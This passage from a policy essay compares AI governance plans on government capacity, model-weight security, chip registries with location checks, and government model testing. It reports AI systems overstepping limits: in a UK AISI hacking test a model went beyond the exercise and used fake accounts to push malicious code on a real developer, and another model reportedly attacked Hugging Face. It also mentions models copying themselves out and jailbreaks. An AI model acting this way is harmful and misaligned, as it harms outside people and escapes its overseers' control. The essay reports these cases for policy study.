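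The first premise is that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, is a real possibility within ten years. They do not defend it, but they don't need the probability to be high. In a July article, Bullock (2026) wrote that even a small chance is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, but they also want more expertise in government.

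They also assume deep uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring and how best to govern it. MIRI's researchers would disagree, since they think the danger is already clear enough to justify a halt. The premise also creates a problem for the strategy, because if nobody knows how best to govern AI, it is hard to be confident that officials will use their new capacity well.

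The third premise is that governments will inevitably have to oversee a transformative technology with important military uses. Winter and Bullock compare such a technology to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. Their best argument to people who dislike regulation rests on this premise. If rules are coming anyway, informed officials will probably write better ones than officials who start in a panic. Someone who thinks ignorance keeps governments from interfering could still disagree.

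Finally, they argue that capacity takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until they need it. Agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible powers. The powers need to be flexible because technical definitions go out of date quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the fixed figure was probably meant to reassure smaller companies.

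From these premises they conclude that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worthwhile for its 5% chance of helping. With stakes this high, money is almost irrelevant, but a measure that can improve the transition can usually also worsen it, and a 5% chance of helping does not outweigh a 6% chance of doing equal harm. They partly allow for this by limiting the argument to measures that seem likely to do good overall, but most of the difficulty is in identifying those measures. Political capital is also scarcer than money, and a government that uses it on one AI bill may have none left for the next.

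Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can oversee the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials little power to abuse. They leave expanded emergency powers off their list because governments could use them to entrench themselves. When they wrote, the US Department of War was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and they thought the government appeared to be abusing emergency authorities to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they also note that officials might need the same powers in a real emergency. The data-centre law in the example above has the same problem.

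They also discuss democratic legitimacy, since agencies can update rules quickly partly by bypassing legislatures and public consultation. They answer that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to something less democratic, such as a secret crash programme. They respond to proposals to leave oversight to private bodies by arguing that a competent public office would still have to license and supervise those bodies.

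Another objection is that delay favours the industry. While governments prepare, AI companies grow richer and more businesses come to depend on them, so strict rules become harder to impose. In the earlier example, switching late to licensing was worth 7. If delay reduced that to 3, the ability to switch would be worth nothing. Lempert and colleagues, who favour adaptive strategies, warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. One remedy is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger action. Winter and Bullock mention such conditional rules as one possibility but do not say what the triggers should be.

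The burden may not be negligible either. When it announced *Radical Optionality*, the Institute for Law & AI accepted that some safety measures slow innovation, and claimed only that a useful class of policies does not. Reporting can take very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Audits take more work, and badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets. Whether the burden stays small therefore depends on how legislators write the rules.

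Bullock argues that the strategy beats the status quo under most worldviews, which is a weaker claim than dominance. The mixed cases make even this claim harder to establish. In *Radical Optionality*, he and Winter say that Aschenbrenner's national project would go better if the government had prepared for it. But if MIRI is right about alignment, a government that ran the project more competently would only reach disaster sooner. Much would then depend on whether the government's new experts persuaded it to stop.

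## Securing model weights

The plans broadly agree that AI companies should protect model weights, but they disagree about how much protection is enough. Stopping criminals takes careful but fairly ordinary security work, while stopping the best intelligence agencies could require new data centres and slower research. Some planners think that level of protection would make the AI race more dangerous.

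### What a thief gains

Running a stolen copy of a leading model costs far less than training the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words. They would also need to know its architecture, which they might work out from the weights. They could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Fist and colleagues point out that if the model could do AI research, a foreign government could use it to build its own models.

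The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because at least one model that was among the best of its time has leaked, and many national security experts told RAND that most top-level state attacks never become public.

### The five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, including hacking, bribery and break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

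| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, company insiders | Very limited access to weights, two independent layers of security |
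| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Specialised hardware around the weights, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight layers |

At level 3, a company has to assume that the thief may be on its own staff. Few employees can access the weights, and they work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. Guards regularly search the premises for unauthorised devices. The company pays an elite outside team to try to break in and gives it access to the code. It also checks its suppliers, including the makers of the air conditioners.

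Level 5 is much more disruptive. A model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. Nobody enters the facility unsupervised, and the physical and personnel rules match those for top-secret government information. Engineers may not plug an outside device into a broken production system to repair it, even if customers have to wait.

Leading models take up terabytes of storage, so one defence at the higher levels is to limit how fast data can leave the system. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about what would stop a top state operation. Some thought level 3 would be enough,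 while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation.

In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) found that engineers could build a level 5 facility with proven technology if it ran only models that had already been trained. Because of its fixed software and limited connections, the facility would suit national security work and emergencies better than ordinary business. Fist and colleagues cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a trial facility and $277–345 million for a larger one.

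Training a model at security level 5 is harder. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the weights in a sealed enclave inside a single building. Large data transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. They also do not know whether a private company can vet its employees thoroughly enough without government help.

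### How close companies are

The leading companies do not appear to publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale, so the evidence comes mainly from their commitments and outside judgements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly level 3. Others have made no public commitment. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI companies could not prevent theft by well-resourced state-backed attackers.

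*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that recommends security level 4 for models able to automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it. The same developer recommends level 2 for models that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If its levels match RAND's, level 2 is a low standard because it does not cover insiders.

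The developer's condition about the rest of the field is understandable, because a company that is alone in paying for strong security bears the cost and the delay, while much of the benefit goes to the public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that market forces will not produce protection against states, and that only governments can provide some of what level 5 requires, such as counterintelligence support.

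Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants companies to be capable of level 5 security by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft standard, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the strongest protection could arrive after the models that most need it.

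### Why each plan wants security

Supporters of a race want to preserve a lead, which is worth little if a rival can copy the winning model. According to *Radical Optionality*, Aschenbrenner thought AI companies had little chance of protecting their weights from a serious Chinese effort to steal them. More cautious plans also depend on a lead. A company will find it hard to pause development for six months of safety work if a competitor has stolen its model and is still improving it.

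The deterrence plan from Hendrycks and colleagues calls for much less security, only enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are more likely to use it and nobody can undo the release.

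The deterrence plan opposes trying to make AI companies secure enough to keep out superpowers. According to the plan, more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Securing the companies would mean removing these people, which would send talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff somewhere isolated. The plan also relies on each superpower being able to spy on and sabotage the other's projects. A state that made its data centres impenetrable might appear to be preparing to seize a monopoly, which could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

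Securing model weights is part of enforcing a halt or a managed slowdown. Inspectors can check the data centres they know about, but a thief could run a stolen model on hidden chips and evade any agreed limits. Security is also important to Plan A because it would keep human-level systems under guard for years.

People who mainly want time for defences have a more modest aim. Todd argues that if attackers can steal models quickly, developers will have little time to add safety measures. Winter and Bullock note that a developer with secure weights can delay releasing a dangerous model until defenders are ready.

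Most of these protections also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of the company. Fist and colleagues mention an unreleased OpenAI model that autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and argue that a secure cluster would be a safer place to test such models. Containment matters most to people who expect misalignment, but it is also useful to anyone testing a system that is good at hacking.

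### How security could backfire

Marsh, in the guest post for the AI Futures Project, accepts that level 5 data centres would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but he lists them among the policies he is unsure about because they might do more harm than good. He worries partly that a company with level 5 security might begin an intelligence explosion without anyone else finding out. "Bad security is kind of like transparency," he writes, because leaks and spying let outsiders see how far a company has got.

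He also worries that strong security could make racing more attractive by letting developers keep what they build. Developers who expect rivals to steal their models quickly have less reason to push ahead.

The argument about incentives seems the weaker of the two at present. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes US companies planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in facilities that are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The risk of theft seems not to have discouraged them much, perhaps because they can still sell their services after a foreign agency has copied a model. That could change if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the value of leading models comes increasingly from automated research inside the company, because a rival with a stolen copy could do the same research.

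The argument about secrecy is more serious, but poor security is a bad way to provide transparency. Spies learn what the model can do and get the model itself, while legislators and independent scientists may learn nothing. Governments could instead require companies to disclose what their internal systems can do. Fist and colleagues describe two bills, introduced in Congress in 2026, that show how this might work. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that, unprompted, show they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Todd would add independent testing, so that officials do not have to rely on the companies' accounts.

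Such reports can leave out the training methods that a competitor would want. Publishing more research, as Plan A proposes, would largely answer Marsh's objection about secrecy, but supporters of a race would lose much of the technical lead they want to protect.

Confidential reports to the US government would still not reassure the Chinese government. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether the project was breaking the agreed limits. They call this idea speculative. Until something like it exists, level 5 security could leave a rival government unsure what a project it fears is doing.

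### How much time security buys

Even perfect security would not keep a capability rare for long. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models trail the leading US models by around eight months, as do open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail by six months to a year. The gap can be smaller for particular dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, OpenAI tested an open-weight model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model.

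Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the companies collect answers from a service that is open to customers. Developers can limit how many questions each account may ask, but they cannot keep a model's answers secret while selling them.

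Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, bringing it to roughly 15 months. AI companies have an interest in a high estimate because it strengthens their case for government help. Fist and colleagues think the lead could exceed two years if chip controls were also tightened.

Research ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Fist and colleagues think the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year, much faster than the threefold fall MIRI's researchers assumed. If Fist and colleagues are right, rivals will need fewer and fewer chips to match a well-guarded model.

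Weight security alone therefore protects a lead of perhaps eight months. If AI changes society over decades, eight months is enough time to repair some vulnerable software but makes little difference to the overall outcome. The lead matters much more if AI automates AI research. Todd thinks an intelligence explosion might then take only three to 12 months by default. A company could also keep its best model for internal use, so outsiders could not distil it. Theft would then be the quickest way to get the model, and security would matter more than the current lead suggests.

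### Which version is robust

Level 3 security for the most capable closed models, combined with confidential reporting and independent testing, comes closest to passing the robustness tests. If AI is a normal technology, companies will have protected valuable property at a moderate cost, and developers will remain free to publish the weights of other models. If dangerous capabilities arrive soon, fewer criminals and terrorists will get them. If alignment proves unachievable, security will reduce the number of reckless groups that have a copy of a developer's system, although it will not prevent the developer from losing control of it. Level 3 is also compatible with deterrence, because it leaves superpowers some ability to watch each other.

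A common standard would help the more careful companies, which would otherwise bear costs that their competitors avoid. Winter and Bullock suggest making compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the US military already does with a cybersecurity programme for its suppliers. Companies that don't want government money could ignore such a rule. The European Union has a broader rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them from theft.

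Level 5 security does not qualify as a general requirement. It could hide a race from the public and alarm a rival government, and if AI progress is gradual, it would slow useful research for little benefit. But level 3 may be far too weak if a state tries to steal a model that can automate AI research, so governments and companies have good reason to prepare for level 5 before they need it. A small government facility that only runs finished models would be a sensible start, and would probably worry China less than a fortified training complex.

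Companies would also have to order suitable chips and design buildings years ahead. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model would leave that model exposed for most of an eight-month lead, so the decision should depend on earlier warning signs, agreed in advance. Reporting and outside testing should be working before a company switches, because they will be harder to impose once it has closed itself off from outsiders.

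## Tracking AI chips and computing power

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are physical objects that a government can count. Marsh describes a chip registry as a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain performance level.

A registry shows where chips are, but not what they are computing. Finding chips mostly takes record-keeping and inspection, while the technology for checking how their owners use them is still at an early stage.

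### How to build a registry

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. To track them, a government would start with the few companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the few factories that can make them, such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Production records are a good guide to how many chips exist but are less reliable for identifying who has them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

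Officials would then follow the chips from buyer to buyer. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip companies and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, to build a registry from chipmakers' customer records. Marsh thinks the Defense Production Act probably already lets the government demand the information it needs about chips on US soil.

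Sales records become less reliable when buyers secretly resell their chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) reported that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments.

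Data-centre owners would have to declare their chips as well. Under MIRI's proposal, this rule would cover anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them into monitored buildings. They might also buy broken chips so that nobody could secretly repair and use them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for companies to report large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

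Analysts can use satellite images to check declarations about the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has large electrical substations and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. Company announcements are a poor substitute for satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies.

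Public researchers can now account for much more of the world's computing power than they could recently, though far from all of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset covered 10–20% of the total. Epoch AI estimated that its data-centre database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

Small clusters are much harder to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Inspectors looking for them would depend on declarations, tips from technicians and undercover purchases. The table shows the sequence Scher and colleagues propose for the search within a country.

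| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach MIRI's 10<sup>24</sup> limit | Deadline for registering | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Declarations, sales records, satellites, inspections |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Declarations, sales records, satellites, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Declarations, sales records, inspections |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Declarations, inspections, undercover purchases |
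| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Declarations, payments to owners, undercover purchases |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline roughly matches the time the owner would need to break the limit. Inspectors would also visit any site that used a suspicious amount of power. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

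### Location checks on the chip

A registry goes out of date when somebody moves the chips, so several groups want the chips themselves to help confirm where they are. GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative, in which a server at a known location sends a signal, or ping, to the chip and times its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

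maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal goes from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. But the check depends on the chip proving its identity with a secret key. A smuggler who extracted the key could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place.

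IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software system for verifying chips' locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking could not work at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities.

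CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, took a middle position. It concluded that location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would produce leads for investigators, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET prefers pings backed by physical inspections. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Scher and colleagues add that owners of existing chips could refuse to install the necessary software, and that a determined state could probably defeat it.

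### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect system for tracking the location of chips would miss some of their most important uses. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A location check would have shown only that those chips were where they were supposed to be.

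IFP describes four ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. Analysts could infer the type of work from metered data such as power use. Security features inside the chips could certify facts about the computation. Inspectors could have a small sample of the work rerun to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could carry out the kind of confidential inspection that the deterrence plan suggests, and then have its memory wiped.

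None of these methods is mature. IFP wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Governments that wanted a reliable deal today would probably need mass inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so an agreement to slow AI development could end up stopping it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes its verification technology would be ready in one or two years. That seems optimistic for such a small field, although a deal between two frightened superpowers would bring in far more money and engineers.

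To speed up the work, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with industry. The consortium would give researchers access to hardware, since a single rack of advanced servers can cost over $3 million, and would coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. It would also hold a contest in which teams ran small clusters and signed mock agreements about how to use them. Prizes would go to teams that cheated undetected and to teams that proved a rival had cheated. This design is sensible because a real treaty would give both sides strong reasons to tamper with the equipment.

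Marsh suggests a package with the narrower goal of limiting a data centre to inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. Operators could run only models on an approved list. They would keep their main source of income, so they would have less reason to fight a deal than if officials unplugged their chips. The government would pay for prototypes, test them in small data centres and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

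An inference-only rule would become less effective as models got better at research. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can automate AI development, people could use it to find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. The model might run legally in an inspected data centre while somebody used its discoveries on hidden chips.

### Opposite uses for the same records

MIRI's proposed halt would use a chip registry to enforce its training limits. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuing access to the chips. Plan A would use a chip registry to check that nearly all chips had reached its jointly audited data centres.

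Deterrence requires each superpower to know where its rival's largest data centres are, so that it can threaten them. The deterrence plan also needs records of smaller clusters to keep chips away from terrorists. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that Schmidt, who co-wrote the plan, also co-wrote a report in favour of delay-based location checks.

In Washington, the main purpose of tracking chips is to stop smuggling to China. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include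 the act and two other chip bills. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

The act lets the Commerce Department choose the method. An earlier draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed on-site audits, certification by US companies that keep control of their chips, and pings. The committee's version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also refers to "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that only surprise inspections would stop owners from moving incriminating equipment beforehand.

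The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing.

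The Chip Security Act would not produce the registry that a treaty needs, because it covers only exported chips. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, by IFP's estimate, and China would want to know where the chips in the United States were. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, also stresses that it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch, which Plan A would depend on.

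### How accurate a registry must be

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose a country has 10 million chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and hides the remaining 1.5%. It runs those 150,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed:

150,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

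That is about 500 times MIRI's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, which the hidden chips would reach in less than five hours. To keep hidden chips from reaching the limit for the full 100 days, inspectors could miss no more than about 290 of the 10 million chips, so they would have to find 99.997%.

150,000 H100s in one place would draw more than 100 megawatts, so the government would probably have to spread them out. That would make a single very large training run much harder, but a site with 1,000 chips could still exceed MIRI's limit in about a month. Scher and colleagues therefore combine chip tracking with intelligence work, whistleblower programmes and restrictions on research.

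Plan A can tolerate the same 1.5% gap, because the AI Futures Project expects aligned AI to exist before a hidden project of this size could become dangerous. During a halt lasting several decades, a hidden project could become dangerous before aligned AI existed. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If the world's stock grew tenfold, the same 1.5% would give a secret project ten times as much computing power.

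Export controls need much less precision, because they aim to keep China's total well below the US total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's computing power. If enforcement had stopped half of that amount, China would have had about a sixth less computing power, even though 330,000 H100-equivalents would still have got through.

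The smuggling figures also suggest that finding 98.5% would be difficult. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, the smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the two countries' combined stock, twice the 1.5% that Plan A allows to remain unfound. Inspectors would have to find many chips whose owners already have experience hiding them. Chinese police could find them more easily than US analysts, but the US government would then have to trust the results.

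A registry of sites with more than about 10,000 chips would be useful for all of these purposes. Governments could start one without a treaty, using company records and satellite images, and would lose little if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Including smaller clusters would cost more, intrude on more people and help fewer of the plans, and only a halt would require counting clusters as small as 16 chips.

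### Surveillance

Critics have compared Plan A's chip rules to a global panopticon. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble those the US applies to potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover ordinary phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

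Alexander notes that the Trump administration adopted several chip controls in January 2026, including checks on buyers and their customers, and that hardly anyone protested. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most strictly regulated in the country.

This is a good defence of a registry but a weaker one of monitoring what chips compute. One online critic, to whom the AI Futures Project replied, objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people send to AI systems and receive from them. Plan A reserves only a small share of computing power for services that keep no record of users' conversations, and the critic sees little to stop governments from dropping this protection. If companies and politicians came to rely on AI for advice, officials could learn almost everything about their plans.

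One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would be worse in an uncontrolled race, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. The author added that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it.

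A registry that records only owners, locations and quantities avoids most of this danger, but monitoring computation does not, at least until someone develops methods that reveal only whether an operator has broken a rule. Civil libertarians therefore have their own reason to support research on such methods, because without it governments that wanted to enforce a deal would probably use more intrusive ones.

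### Evasion and better algorithms

Location checks give buyers a reason to smuggle chips that lack them, or to buy from makers that the US government does not control. China is drafting a plan to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, with at least 80% of the technology from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Chinese factories may not be able to make enough chips, but if they do, a registry based on US sales will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

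IFP proposes tightening controls on chipmaking equipment so that US companies make nearly all AI chips. Planners disagree about whether export controls make a deal with China more likely. IFP also argues that reliable location checks would let the United States approve more exports to friendly countries, which would give some honest buyers a reason to accept the checks.

Better algorithms could make even a complete registry obsolete. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, one chip will do the work of today's 16-chip cluster in about two and a half years. At the tenfold rate that Fist and colleagues think possible, it would take little more than a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

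MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, while Plan A would try to slow algorithmic progress without making research secret. When a commenter urged limits on what researchers could tell one another, the AI Futures Project said it was open to the idea if political support appeared, but warned that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Better algorithms would weaken export controls less, because they would help both countries and the one with more chips would keep its advantage.

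### A list of targets

An accurate registry would also help anyone planning an attack. *Turning industrial safety buffers into AI inference sites* (Li, 2026) mentions military attacks on large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The biggest sites are already visible from space, but a leaked registry could expose smaller ones and show where the most valuable chips were. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping the full registry at home and letting foreign inspectors check samples, as Scher and colleagues suggest for sales records.

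The deterrence plan depends on this vulnerability. Plan A's mutual off-switches would go further, and the critic of its surveillance rules warns that a government might use them in an unrelated dispute. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than the US economy, China might gain from a shutdown that hit both countries. But a registry does not need an off-switch, so governments could start counting chips without giving a rival the power to shut the chips down.

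## Building government capacity to test and understand AI

Every plan in the earlier comparison, from MIRI's halt to the White House's Action Plan, supports building government capacity to monitor and test AI, though the plans disagree about what should happen after a test. A chip registry shows who owns computing power but not what the owners' models can do. To learn that, officials have to test the models themselves or rely on what the companies report.

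### What officials need

Expert staff are hard to recruit. Marsh notes that the federal government pays less than AI specialists can earn elsewhere, even at nonprofits. He also warns that hiring only people who share the administration's exact views leads to poor judgement, and that placing specialists under managers who know little about AI puts good candidates off. His remedies include a reserve corps of AI experts and secondments from organisations that would keep paying most of the person's salary.

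Testers need access to models before release, often with the safeguards switched off, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether it was capable of carrying it out. They also need secure facilities, in case a model that is good at hacking attacks something outside the test.

Foreign developers are unlikely to hand over unreleased models, so governments have to rely partly on intelligence agencies. Fist and colleagues would bring US intelligence specialists on Chinese technology into one joint organisation. It would warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk or when companies were getting round export controls.

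The results also have to reach someone with authority. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to be able to communicate directly with a senior White House or cabinet official. Marsh would also create a joint select committee of Congress, perhaps for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena the heads of AI companies. He argues that Congress offers more continuity than the executive, whose priorities can change every four years.

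### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The test went wrong and both organisations investigated it, so the public record is unusually full.

AISI needs access to a model to evaluate it, and AI companies give that access voluntarily. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes tests before and after a model's deployment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the version of Mythos 5 used in the AISI test lacked the safeguards against hacking that the company puts on its generally released models.

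AISI's testers set Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. As usual, they gave the model internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

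AISI published an incident report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation into why the model behaved as it did.

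AISI had no power to order Anthropic to change or withdraw the model, so its main decisions were about its own laboratory. AISI usually gives its findings to the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards. It also publishes broader results for policymakers, but its main public report is not meant to recommend policies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

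### The two institutes in late 2026

AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began work in November 2023 and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. Testers got past the safeguards of every system, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

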